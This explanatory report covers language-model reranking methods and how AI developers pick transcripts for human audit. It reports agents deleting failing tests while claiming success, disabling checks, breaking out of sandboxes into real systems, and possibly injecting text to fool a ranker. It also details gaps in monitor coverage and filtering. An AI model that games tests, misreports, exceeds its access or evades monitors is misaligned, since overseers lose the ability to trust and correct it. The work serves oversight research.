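# Listwise reranking by language models for choosing which AI outputs humans audit

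## What is listwise reranking, and what would a safety audit use it for?

AI developers check how their systems behave partly by having people read the systems' outputs. An output may be a single answer or a transcript, which is the full record of an AI agent's run, including its messages, its tool calls and their results. Developers have far more outputs than people can read, and only a small share are harmful. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 outputs in a week, 20 of them harmful, and its reviewers have time to read 200 (the review budget). The base rate, which is the share of outputs that are harmful, is then 0.2%. Reviewers who pick outputs at random will find 0.4 harmful ones a week on average, and in about two weeks out of three they will find none.

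Listwise reranking is one possible way to improve the choice of outputs to audit. It comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. A language model receives several texts at once and a description of what someone is looking for, then ranks the texts from best to worst match. In an audit, the texts would be AI outputs, and the description would specify a behaviour the developer wants to catch. Reviewers would start at the top of the list and stop when their time ran out.

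### How search engines rerank

Good ranking models are too slow to run over a whole collection, so search engines work in stages. In *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) started from 8.8 million short passages of web text. BM25, an old formula that takes little compute and scores a passage by the query words in it, picked out 1,000. A neural network then scored each of those separately against the query, and a second network compared the best 50 two at a time. Comparing 50 passages in both orders takes 2,450 comparisons, which is practical, while comparing all 1,000 would take 999,000.

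Later stages can remove bad candidates but cannot recover good ones that BM25 dropped. Nogueira and colleagues therefore want the first stage to pass along many candidates, including irrelevant ones. In the textbook definition, from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020), a reranker takes a list and returns a permutation of it, so it cannot add new candidates.

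In an audit, the query is a description of the behaviour sought, the documents are outputs, and the ranker is the language model that orders them. A first-stage filter, perhaps a keyword search or a small classifier, may decide which outputs the ranker receives. Keyword search seems like a poor choice because a method like BM25 returns only passages that share a word with the query, and an agent that deletes an inconvenient test is unlikely to describe this as "sabotage".

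In a safety audit, the reviewer's verdict that an output is harmful takes the place of relevance in search. Lin and colleagues stress that relevance is one person's opinion, and the same difficulty applies to verdicts of harm. When two assessors judge the same documents, a commonly cited figure for their overlap is 60%, and studies range from about 30% to above 70%. In one of their examples, an assessor has to decide whether a grizzly attack counts when the request is for documents on black bear attacks. Auditors would similarly have to decide whether an output is harmful when an agent switches off a safety check and openly says so. This disagreement affects comparisons between ranking systems less than absolute scores, because changing the assessors usually leaves the order of the systems almost intact.

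An audit also has more items to rank than a web search does, and more time to rank them. A web reranker has a fraction of a second to order a short list. *LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) studies a task closer to an audit, which is ranking a whole database of documents, such as résumés, for a user who cannot read them all but can wait for a good answer.

### Four ways to rank four transcripts

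Take an invented case. The description reads: "The agent weakened a test or safeguard to get its task done." There are four transcripts.

- **A:** The agent repairs a bug in a date parser, and the tests pass.
- **B:** The agent cannot repair a failing test, deletes it, and reports that all tests pass.
- **C:** The agent turns off a database's integrity check to speed up a query, and mentions this in its summary.
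- **D:** The agent drafts a release note.

A reviewer would presumably want B first and C second, with A and D some way behind.

**Pointwise scoring** grades each transcript in a separate call. The model, acting as a judge, gets the description and one transcript and returns a grade. Suppose transcripts A, B, C and D get 0, 3, 2 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. A program sorts them, putting B first and C second, but it needs another rule to separate A and D, which tie. The program can get finer scores by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability that the model gave to "yes", though some commercial services hide that probability. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, see calibration as a deeper problem. Because the scores come from separate calls, 0.7 for one text has to mean the same as 0.7 for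 another. They consider this very hard to achieve, and unnecessary when only the order matters.

Their alternative is **pairwise ranking**. The model gets two transcripts and returns the one that fits the description better. The order of the texts can affect a language model's choice, so Qin and colleagues ask about every pair twice, once in each order. A text chosen both times gets one point, and if the two answers conflict, each text gets half a point. Four transcripts make six pairs, which require twelve calls. If B beats the other three, C beats A and D, and the model's choice between A and D changes with their order, the totals are 3 for B, 2 for C, and 0.5 each for A and D.

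*A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced **setwise ranking**, which shows the model several texts and asks for only the best one. Given all four transcripts, the model picks B. Given the remaining three, it picks C. A third call compares A and D. For longer lists, Zhuang and colleagues keep the sets small and use an ordinary sorting algorithm to choose which texts to compare next.

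In **listwise ranking**, the model gets all four transcripts, labeled with numbers or letters, and returns the whole order without scores, such as B > C > A > D. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (Sun et al., 2023) used this format on lists of 100 passages, which were too long for the models available at the time. The method was to rank the bottom 20 passages, move the window up ten places, rank again, and continue to the top, so that a good passage near the bottom could move up the list. Another method is to shuffle the texts into small random batches, rank each batch, repeat, and average the positions. The security firm Bishop Fox released raink, a tool that works this way, and SiftRank is its successor.

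A long answer gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Language models still sometimes leave texts out of the list, name one twice, refuse the task, or return a different order when the input order changes. In *SPD*, Laftchiev, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 32 billion parameters to order 50 items. It typically named between 21 and 27 of them and completed about 1% of the lists. Their program appended the missing items in input order, which was harmless enough in their experiments. In a review queue, however, this convention could put an output at the bottom because the ranker never mentioned it.

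The number of calls differs enormously between the four.

| Method | Texts per call | Calls for N texts | Calls for 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | N | 100 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 2 | N² − N | 9,900 |
| Setwise, best of all that remain | up to N | N − 1 | 99 |
| Setwise, sets of three with heapsort, top ten only | 3 | grows with N + k log N for the top k | 123 (measured) |
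| Listwise, window of 20 moving by ten | 20 | about N/10 per pass | 9 |

The measured figure comes from *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Zhuang and colleagues' formula gives about 42 calls for this case, which is too low because it includes only the k log N term, with the logarithm taken to the base of the set size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Perić and colleagues, 2025) adds the roughly N calls needed to build the sorting structure, which brings the estimate much closer to the measured figure.

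The number of calls is also a poor measure of cost. Li and colleagues tried a method that shows the model all the remaining passages in each call and has it pick the best and the worst. It orders all 100 passages in 50 calls but uses about 255,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The heapsort method makes 123 calls and uses 68,500 tokens, though it ranks only the top ten. With transcripts instead of short passages, tokens would probably account for most of the cost.

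### How to measure a ranking

In the earlier example, the developer has 10,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, and can read 200. Suppose a ranker puts 15 of the harmful ones in its top 200.

Precision is the share of the outputs reviewers read that are harmful, here 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. Recall at budget is the share of all harmful outputs that reviewers read, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Random picking would give 0.2% precision and 2% recall. Recall at budget matters most for an audit, but it is the hardest to know in practice because nobody has counted the harmful outputs that went unread.

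AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. If B and C are harmful and a ranker returns B, A, C, D, then three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average. When harm is rare, a high AUROC can make a ranker look more useful than it is. At an AUROC of 0.95, the average harmful output in the queue of 10,000 has about 500 harmless ones ahead of it, but the reviewers read only the first 200 outputs.

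Search researchers mostly report nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. They divide each relevant text's grade by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its position, add up the results for the first ten places, and divide that sum by the highest sum any order could achieve. With a single relevant text of grade 1, the result is 1 if that text comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, and 0 if it comes eleventh. This suits a person who glances at one page of results. But a reviewer who reads 200 outputs will still read a harmful one in eleventh place, so a higher nDCG@10 does not necessarily improve an audit. One measure also cannot substitute for another. Laftchiev and colleagues report that one ranker had an AUROC of 0.59 and a recall of 0.79 within the first ten places on an internal dataset at Meta.

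### From learning to rank to language models

Researchers have worked on "learning to rank", in which a model learns from documents that people have already judged, since at least the mid-2000s. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that such models should learn from whole lists instead of pairs. In January 2019 the first ranker built on BERT, a language model from Google, raised the best test score on a leaderboard for web passages from 0.281 to 0.359 within a week. By 2022 researchers were ranking with only a prompt to a language model, one text per call. In 2023 they began to ask general-purpose models for a whole sorted list, as Sun and colleagues did in April and Ma and colleagues (2023) did in May, in *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model*. GPT-4 reached an nDCG@10 of 0.756 on a standard set of 43 web queries, against 0.506 for BM25.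 When Qin and colleagues gave the same list prompt to an open model with 20 billion parameters, very few of the answers were usable. These results are now out of date, as are the conclusions people drew from them about which method is best. *Re³Rank* (2026) notes that recent listwise rerankers write out their reasoning before they give an order, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes pointwise rerankers that also reason. Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, tested two models and found for both that grading passages one at a time beat selection from a list on 13 of 14 datasets. Their list usually held 100 passages at once, so the finding is weak evidence about batches of ten.

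### Where an audit differs from a search

Search benchmarks nearly always contain a relevant item, and the public test lists that Laftchiev and colleagues used hold exactly one each. A week of outputs may contain no harmful ones, and most batches of ten certainly will not, but the ranker still returns an order. If the reviewers read their 200 outputs and find nothing, they cannot tell from the order alone whether the week had no harmful outputs or the ranker missed them. Pointwise grades are a little more informative here, since a judge can give every output a zero. Recall and nDCG are also undefined when there are no harmful outputs, because both become zero divided by zero.

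The other difference is what the writer of a text stands to gain. People who write web pages want them ranked near the top, and search engines have long had to deal with pages that use tricks to get there. In an audit, the incentive is to be ranked low. An agent that has deleted a test and reported success is better off, by its own standards, if nobody opens the transcript. It also wrote much of the text that the ranker will read, and it could include injected text, which addresses the ranker and tries to change its verdict. When such a trick makes a search engine miss one good page, another page can usually provide the same answer, but a transcript missed in an audit may be the only one that shows the problem.

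## How do AI developers choose which transcripts people read?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use language models to read transcripts of their own agents' actions and pass worrying cases to staff. This is usually called offline monitoring. The monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted, so it can reveal harm but not prevent it. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship study from the AI policy research institute GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known to have published anything about their offline monitoring.

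A monitor judges one transcript, or part of one, at a time. The two companies differ mostly in what happens next.

### OpenAI grades transcripts by severity

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work its employees give to coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. It received the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). OpenAI also ran other monitors over each transcript, including some that used older models.

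The system sorts conversations into severity levels. OpenAI reserves the highest for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model follows a hidden plan of its own. A moderate alert brings in people from the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team, and OpenAI sends the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that the system monitored tens of millions of transcripts in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level.

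Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, moderate alerts came up about once in 20,000 conversations. There were roughly 46 a week, which a small team can read in full. OpenAI therefore had little need to rank these alerts, but it did need a threshold, which depends heavily on calibration. If an updated monitor scored every conversation slightly more harshly, their order would stay the same, but more would be rated "moderate" and the reviewers would have more to read.

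It is harder to tell how much the system misses. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as other incidents. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this comparison if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The objection seems right, because the comparison doesn't show when the monitor misses a subtle case that no employee noticed either, and catching subtle cases is the main reason to have a monitor.

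### Anthropic narrows its traffic in stages

An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of Claude. One monitor processes only completions, the text the agent writes, and the other also processes the prompts. Anthropic does not run both on all traffic, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, lists the share of each kind of traffic that they cover.

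| Traffic | Monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent software | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
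| All other traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These are shares of exchanges, and a transcript may contain hundreds of exchanges. If a transcript has ten high-impact tool calls and the system samples each one independently at 25%, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 94%. Overall, about half of the text from agent software passes through the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point. The table is partly out of date, because Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agentic use of its frontier models.

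Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the later stages in more detail. Whatever the completion-only monitor flags also goes to the prompt-and-completion monitor, which at that time flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. A second stage then removed 95% of those flags by filtering out common kinds of false alarm. So out of every 100,000 exchanges the prompt-and-completion monitor read, it flagged about 1,000, and about 50 remained after the second stage.

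Even those were too many for people to read one by one, so Anthropic used hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises pieces of activity and then summarises the summaries. A researcher received about 30 transcript summaries a week this way. Counting the flags from both monitors, researchers in AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) read roughly 50 trajectories a week. The August report gives the same figure.

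Anthropic had already used hierarchical summarisation to monitor its Computer Use service, in which Claude operates a computer for a customer. The company used the summaries to identify users who might be doing harm. Staff then reviewed those users and took action when they confirmed a violation.

Anthropic's 50 a week is close to OpenAI's 46, but probably for different reasons. OpenAI's figure counts the conversations that crossed a threshold, so it could double in a bad month. Anthropic's looks more like a limit on how many transcripts people can review, with the earlier stages adjusted to stay within it.

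Incidents at Anthropic show two ways a harmful transcript can fail to reach a human reviewer. In one incident, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitoring did not cover that agent, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. In two others, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted jobs in bulk. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later stages never brought them to a researcher. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that its second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and says it would have liked these cases to surface too. A better ordering of flagged transcripts might have helped with the two flagged incidents, but not with the first, where there was no flagged transcript to rank.

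People also read some transcripts that no model picked out. To check the models that monitor training and grade behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by searching for particular strings, or by other methods that do not use a model's scores. They did not see many important cases that the models had missed. This check is sensible but weak when harm is rare. If people read 500 random transcripts and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

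### How often does a flagged case reach a person?

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. In Anthropic's April results, the completion-only monitor flagged 72% of single synthetic completions and 96% of a set of stealthy conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful task alongside its official one. The prompt-and-completion monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour.

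GovAI argues that such numbers do not let outsiders judge the system, because later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged. Outsiders need to know how often a test case gets through the whole pipeline and reaches a person. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor flags 95% of the attacks it sees but covers only half the traffic, and the next stage keeps 80% of the true cases it receives. If these losses are independent, 38% of attacks reach a reader (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8), although the company could truthfully publish the 95% figure.

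The study asks companies to report five things:

- the share of outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the share of those that the reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection
- evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

On the last point, GovAI is in effect asking companies to make the attacks realistic, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise. The second figure is recall at budget, measured on planted cases instead of real ones.

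Anthropic's April update contains one small test of this kind, so the criticism is slightly too strong. Staff took five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people acted out attacks and added them to a day of real traffic. The pipeline surfaced four. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 28% to above 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the second stage behind its completion-only monitor. It also changed its filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may not apply to the current pipeline. Repeating the test with a few hundred planted transcripts after each change would give outsiders a much better estimate of recall.

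### The search of 481 million transcripts

In the summer of 2026, in addition to its routine offline monitoring, Anthropic had to search its old records for a particular kind of incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to check whether Claude had done anything similar during cybersecurity evaluations. As of April, its regular offline monitoring had not covered most evaluations, but the company logged most of the transcripts and could go back to them.

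The first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Within a day it found three incidents, comprising six runs, which Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to the prompt in each incident, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

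The search had also missed another set of runs with internet access. In one of them, dating from January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) that its scan "relied on an agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The term normally means that an AI agent explores the records and decides where to look, whereas a conventional scan applies the same test to every record. An agentic search can be much faster, but it is harder to know afterwards what it skipped. Anthropic's search apparently failed in gathering candidates, not in judging them, since Anthropic found the fourth incident once it scanned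 the transcripts it had missed. A search engine can fail in the same way when BM25 drops a good passage while gathering candidates.

The second search was far wider. It took in roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. It had two stages:

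1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done the second stage, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 770 years of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic, since each run in the four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

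The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but this was not a hard test because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. It also knew that all four involved internet access, which the first stage looked for. The result is good evidence that few incidents of this type remain in those records. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because Claude never saw transcripts with no sign of internet access.

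The August report describes another retrospective review that was similar in form. For almost a year, traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers had run without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. About 133 million exchanges took place in that time. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 classify the retained transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, this flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A set of 62 is small enough for people to read without ranking it first.

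### Which of these steps are rankings?

No step in these pipelines is plainly a ranking. Most are filters, and the others are mainly pointwise scores.

| Step | Volume | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severity levels | Tens of millions to about 1,000 in five months | Score with a threshold |
| Anthropic's sampling | From all down to 0.02%, by type of traffic | Random filter |
| Anthropic's prompt-and-completion monitor | Flags about 1% | Yes-or-no score, used as a filter |
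| Anthropic's second stage | Drops 95% of those flags | Filter |
| Anthropic's hierarchical summaries | About 30 a week reach a researcher | Closest to a ranking |
| Scan for internet access | 481 million to 9.2 million | Filter |
| Claude's review of the flagged transcripts | 9.2 million to four incidents | Judgement of each transcript |

Hierarchical summarisation comes closest to listwise reranking because its purpose is to surface the *most* concerning actions. To find those, a model must compare cases in some way, whether by scoring each one or by reading many summaries side by side. Reading summaries side by side would be similar to listwise ranking, although the model would work from summaries and need not produce a full order.

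A listwise ranker would therefore fit most naturally between Anthropic's monitors and its researchers. Instead of a filter dropping 950 of every 1,000 flags, a ranker could order all 1,000, and the researchers could read from the top until they ran out of time. They would read no more than they do now, but the other flags would stay in the queue, so someone could read further down in a quiet week or after an incident. However, a ranker would not necessarily have brought the two bulk deletions to the researchers' attention. If its instructions had put the same emphasis on the most dangerous behaviour, it would probably have ranked an accidental deletion too low for anyone to reach.

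Ranking would help OpenAI less at the moderate level, where people can already review every alert. It could be useful below that level, among conversations that the monitor rated slightly odd but not serious enough for an alert. Reviewers with spare time could start with the oddest, and their findings would also help show whether the alert threshold is set correctly.

A search like the one in September is harder. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned. If a ranker had ordered the 9.2 million flagged transcripts with an AUROC of 0.999, which would be extraordinarily good, the average harmful run would still have had about 9,200 harmless ones ahead of it. A yes-or-no judge that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would also leave staff with about 9,200 harmless transcripts. Neither method is enough alone at this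 scale, but the judge could first cut the 9.2 million transcripts to several thousand, and the ranker could then put those in order for people to read.

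## How does batched ranking with random repeats work?

Several thousand transcripts are still too many for a ranker to order in one call, but it can order small groups, and a program can combine the results. *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (Gross, 2025) describes SiftRank, a tool that does this for computer security problems. When a vendor fixes a security hole, it usually releases a patch with a vague advisory. Researchers who want to understand the hole must then work out which of perhaps 2,000 changed functions (blocks of code that each do one job) contains the fix.

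Gross first had a language model score every function against the advisory, but the scores were inconsistent. Asking the model to put the functions in order worked for short lists, but the model left functions out of long ones. So Gross split the list into random groups of about ten, had the model order each group, and repeated this with new groups. A function that matters should rank near the top of any group. Gross presented the idea in June 2024 while at Bishop Fox, which turned it into raink. SiftRank followed in 2025 with a better rule for when to stop.

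### The steps

SiftRank has three main settings. The batch size S is usually ten, the maximum number of trials T is 50, and the stability window W is five trials. In the terms of an audit, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the outputs and deal them into batches of S.
2. Have the ranker order each batch. An output's place in its batch, from 1 to S, is its position for this trial.
3. Update each output's mean position over the trials so far, and sort all the outputs by it.
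4. Find the inflection point, which is where the curve of sorted means bends most sharply.
5. Run more trials until the order or the inflection point has stayed the same for W trials in a row, or until there have been T trials.
6. If the whole order has settled, go to step 8. Otherwise keep the outputs on the good side of the inflection point and freeze the rest in their current order.
7. Start a new round from step 1 with only the outputs that remain, unless there is just one.
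8. Rebuild the full list, with the last survivors first, then the outputs frozen most recently, and so on back to those frozen in the first round.

Gross illustrates the inflection point with 536 internet domain endings, such as .com and .pizza, ranked by how closely they relate to theoretical mathematics. After five trials, the strongest candidates had means between about 1 and 3, and the weak ones had means of 5 or more. The inflection point was at about 3.6, and 44 endings advanced to the next round. After six rounds, which took 12 seconds and cost four cents, .phd, .science and .degree ranked highest.

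Raink is simpler. It runs a fixed number of trials, ten by default, and keeps a fixed share of the list each time, such as the top half.

With thousands of outputs, the exact order will almost never stay the same for five trials, so in practice the inflection point determines when a round ends. This tests where the inflection point is, but not which outputs fall on either side of it, so outputs close to it may still be changing sides when the trials stop.

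### An example with 12 outputs

Suppose a developer has twelve outputs, A to L, and wants to find cases where the agent weakened a test or safeguard. In K the agent deleted a failing test, and in F it lowered a test's pass mark so that its code would pass. In C it rewrote a test because the user had asked it to, which is harmless but looks similar. The other nine are routine. With batches of four, three trials take nine calls. Each cell shows the ranker's order, with the output most in need of review first.

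| Trial | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K, F, A, I | C, J, D, G | H, L, B, E |
| 2 | K, C, H, B | F, D, L, E | A, J, G, I |
| 3 | K, J, D, E | H, F, G, I | C, A, L, B |

F came second, first and second, so its mean position is 5/3, or 1.67. The full list of means is K 1.00, C 1.33, F and H 1.67, A and J 2.00, D and L 2.67, G 3.33, B 3.67, and E and I 4.00.

K correctly ranks first, but F ties with a routine output and ranks behind C, even though C and F were never in the same batch. In trial 1, F happened to share a batch with K, so it could place no higher than second. In trial 3, the ranker mistakenly put H above F.

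Twelve outputs are too few to show a clear bend, so this example follows raink's rule and keeps the upper half: K, C, F, H, A and J. Six outputs fill only one batch of four, so a different pair is left out of each trial. Suppose the ranker returns K, F, C, A, then F, C, H, J, then K, H, A, J. Averaged over the two trials each output took part in, the new means are K 1.0, F 1.5, C and H 2.5, A 3.5 and J 4.0. F has moved ahead of C because it ranked above C in both trials they shared. The final list is K, F, C, H, A, J, followed by the six frozen outputs D, L, G, B, E and I. A reviewer with time to read two outputs would now read K and F, the two harmful ones, instead of K and C, the top two after the first round.

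### Missing and repeated outputs

Because language models sometimes return faulty lists, Bishop Fox built raink to check that each call returns every item it received, and to retry if it doesn't. SiftRank labels the outputs in a batch and has the ranker return only the labels in order, so the program can check an answer by comparing two sets of labels. This also keeps answers short, averaging about 40 tokens in Gross's main test, which used batches of five items.

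Retrying won't help if the ranker refuses every time. This is a particular concern for audits because outputs about weapons or abuse are more likely than most to make a language model refuse. Since the batches change from trial to trial, a program could find the output that the failed batches share and send it straight to a person. Checking labels also won't catch a complete but careless answer.

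A smaller problem arises when a list doesn't divide evenly into batches. A list of 536, for example, makes 53 batches of ten with six items left over. SiftRank leaves those six out of the first trial and includes them in the second. Each item's mean should then cover only the trials that included it. Putting the leftovers in a short batch would be worse, because the last item in a batch of three gets position 3, which is a good result in a batch of ten. The to-do list in the documentation for Bishop Fox's *raink* (2025) mentions unexplained small batches near the end of a run and the need to ensure that every item is included.

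### How many calls it takes

One trial over N outputs takes N/S calls, so a round of T trials takes NT/S. If each round keeps a fraction f of the outputs, the second round costs f times as much as the first, the third f² times as much, and so on. The series 1 + f + f² + … adds up to 1/(1 − f), so the whole run takes about

calls ≈ NT / (S(1 − f)).

The number of calls therefore grows in proportion to N, as long as T has a ceiling.

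For a patch with 1,651 changed functions, raink used batches of ten, ten trials and f = 1/2. The formula gives 3,302 calls. Gross's website, noperator.dev, reports 3,280 calls, a running time of five minutes and a cost of 30 cents. Repeatedly halving 1,651 and counting the whole batches in each round (165, 82, 41 and so on, with at least one per round) gives 328, and ten trials make exactly 3,280. The reported output tokens also come to exactly 90 per call. These counts look calculated rather than logged from a real run, which would probably include some retries, so the close match between 3,280 and 3,302 does little to confirm the formula.

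With the same settings, the queue of 10,000 outputs would take 20,000 calls, compared with 10,000 for pointwise scoring. Each ranking call holds ten outputs, so the ranker would process 200,000 outputs, counting repeats, which is 20 times as many as a judge that reads each output once. Most of this processing comes from the trials in the early rounds. The first round accounts for half of all calls when f is 1/2, and for nine tenths when the cut keeps only a tenth of the outputs.

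### What the security tests found

Gross's main test of SiftRank used a patch for a SonicWall firewall. The January 2025 advisory said attackers could bypass the login, and mentioned session cookies. The patch changed 2,197 functions. A language model first summarised each function in about four sentences. Because a function's role is often unclear in isolation, Gross also paired functions with the ones they call, which made 2,713 "call chains" of one or two functions each. SiftRank then ranked the chains against the advisory in batches of five.

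The ranking took 7,622 calls and 14 million input tokens. It finished in 99 seconds and cost $0.82 with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Including the summaries and some later analysis, everything took about three minutes and cost $1.47. The first round cut the 2,713 chains to 254, and later rounds cut those to 35, 7 and 2. Judging by the number of calls, the first round stopped after roughly ten trials, well short of the limit of 50, unless there were many retries.

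The flawed function was in the chain that came fourth. Gross instead took the answer from another program, which weighted each function by the number of rounds it had survived divided by its best rank, and grouped functions that call one another into 119 clusters. The top cluster held five functions, including the flawed one, and Gross's claim to have ranked the right answer first refers to this cluster. The flawed function had the lowest weight of the five. Even a routine that apparently just writes log messages had a higher weight, probably because so much of the code calls it.

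Ranking the function fourth out of 2,713 is a very good result even without the clustering, since an analyst reading down the list would have reached it quickly. But this is a single case, and Gross counts it among the uses that motivated the method, so the method may suit it unusually well. There was also no baseline, and searching the summaries for "session cookie" might have found the same function at almost no cost. The ranker also worked from short summaries instead of the full code, so the test is little evidence of how well it would handle long documents.

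Bishop Fox's earlier test of raink gives some idea of how much the results vary. In five runs on one patch, with batches of three and 20 trials, raink ranked the right function first three times and within the top 7% on average, so the other two rankings must have averaged about 17% of the way down the list. A reviewer who read only the top 2%, as in the example of 200 outputs out of 10,000, would have missed the function in at least one run and perhaps two.

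Baines's *SiftRanking Canary Intelligence* describes another use of SiftRank, on ten days of attempted attacks recorded by the security company VulnCheck. Ranking the raw records gave unreliable results, so Baines grouped about 70,000 near-duplicate records into roughly 1,400 clusters and had a language model describe each one in plain English. SiftRank ranked the descriptions in about eight minutes. It ranked fourth an attack that installed a remote-controlled program on the victim's machine, the kind of case the company hoped to find. Nobody measured what the ranking missed. Grouping might reduce the number of transcripts to review in an audit just as much, since agents often repeat the same routine work, but auditors could miss a harmful transcript if the one representing its group is harmless.

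### How it compares with similar methods

The best measurements are of a closely related method, *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025), which also shuffles the items several times, cuts each shuffle into blocks and has a model rank the blocks in parallel, but has no later rounds. One test used the 1,000 web passages that BM25 had found for each query, in random order. Three shuffles with blocks of 100 gave an nDCG@10 of 0.709 in eight seconds. Ranking all 1,000 passages at once gave 0.577 in 21 seconds, and sliding windows of 100 passages gave 0.735 in 62 seconds.

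Dedov also ran simulations with a perfect ranker on 100 items in blocks of ten, with each item appearing in two blocks. Ranking the items by the share of comparisons they won, which here is equivalent to mean position, gave an nDCG@10 of only 0.68. All of the loss comes from which items happened to share a block, as with F and K in the example above. PageRank, which gives an item more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, raised the score to 0.76. With more blocks, ranking by share of wins did almost as well as PageRank.

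**Sliding windows** work poorly for a large review budget. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, which uses windows of 20 and steps of ten, only the ten passages in the overlap can move up from one window to the next, which is enough to fill a page of search results. When Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026) cut the window to ten and the step to five in *BlitzRank*, nDCG@10 on a standard set of web queries fell from 0.740 to 0.564, because a pass could move only five passages to the top. Bringing 200 outputs to the top of a queue of 10,000 with the original settings would take about 20 passes of nearly 1,000 calls each. That is about as many calls as the shuffled batches need, but the calls within a pass have to run one after another, while all the batches in a trial can run at the same time.

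**Tournament graphs**, which Agrawal and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, get more information from each call. Ranking ten items compares all 45 pairs at once. If K beats F in one batch and F beats D in another, the program infers that K beats D without asking the model. It records these results in a graph and picks each new batch from the leading items whose places are still uncertain. It stops once the graph shows how each of the top items compares with every other item. If the results form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, it treats the three as tied.

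In a well-known puzzle, you have to find the fastest three of 25 horses without a stopwatch, racing at most five at a time. The best solution takes seven races, and the program finds it with no special knowledge of the puzzle. Agrawal and colleagues also used the program to find the top ten of 100 passages, on 14 datasets with two language models. The program used 40,000 to 42,000 tokens per query, while sliding windows used 54,000 and pairwise ranking used 324,000. All three methods had an average nDCG@10 between 0.564 and 0.570.

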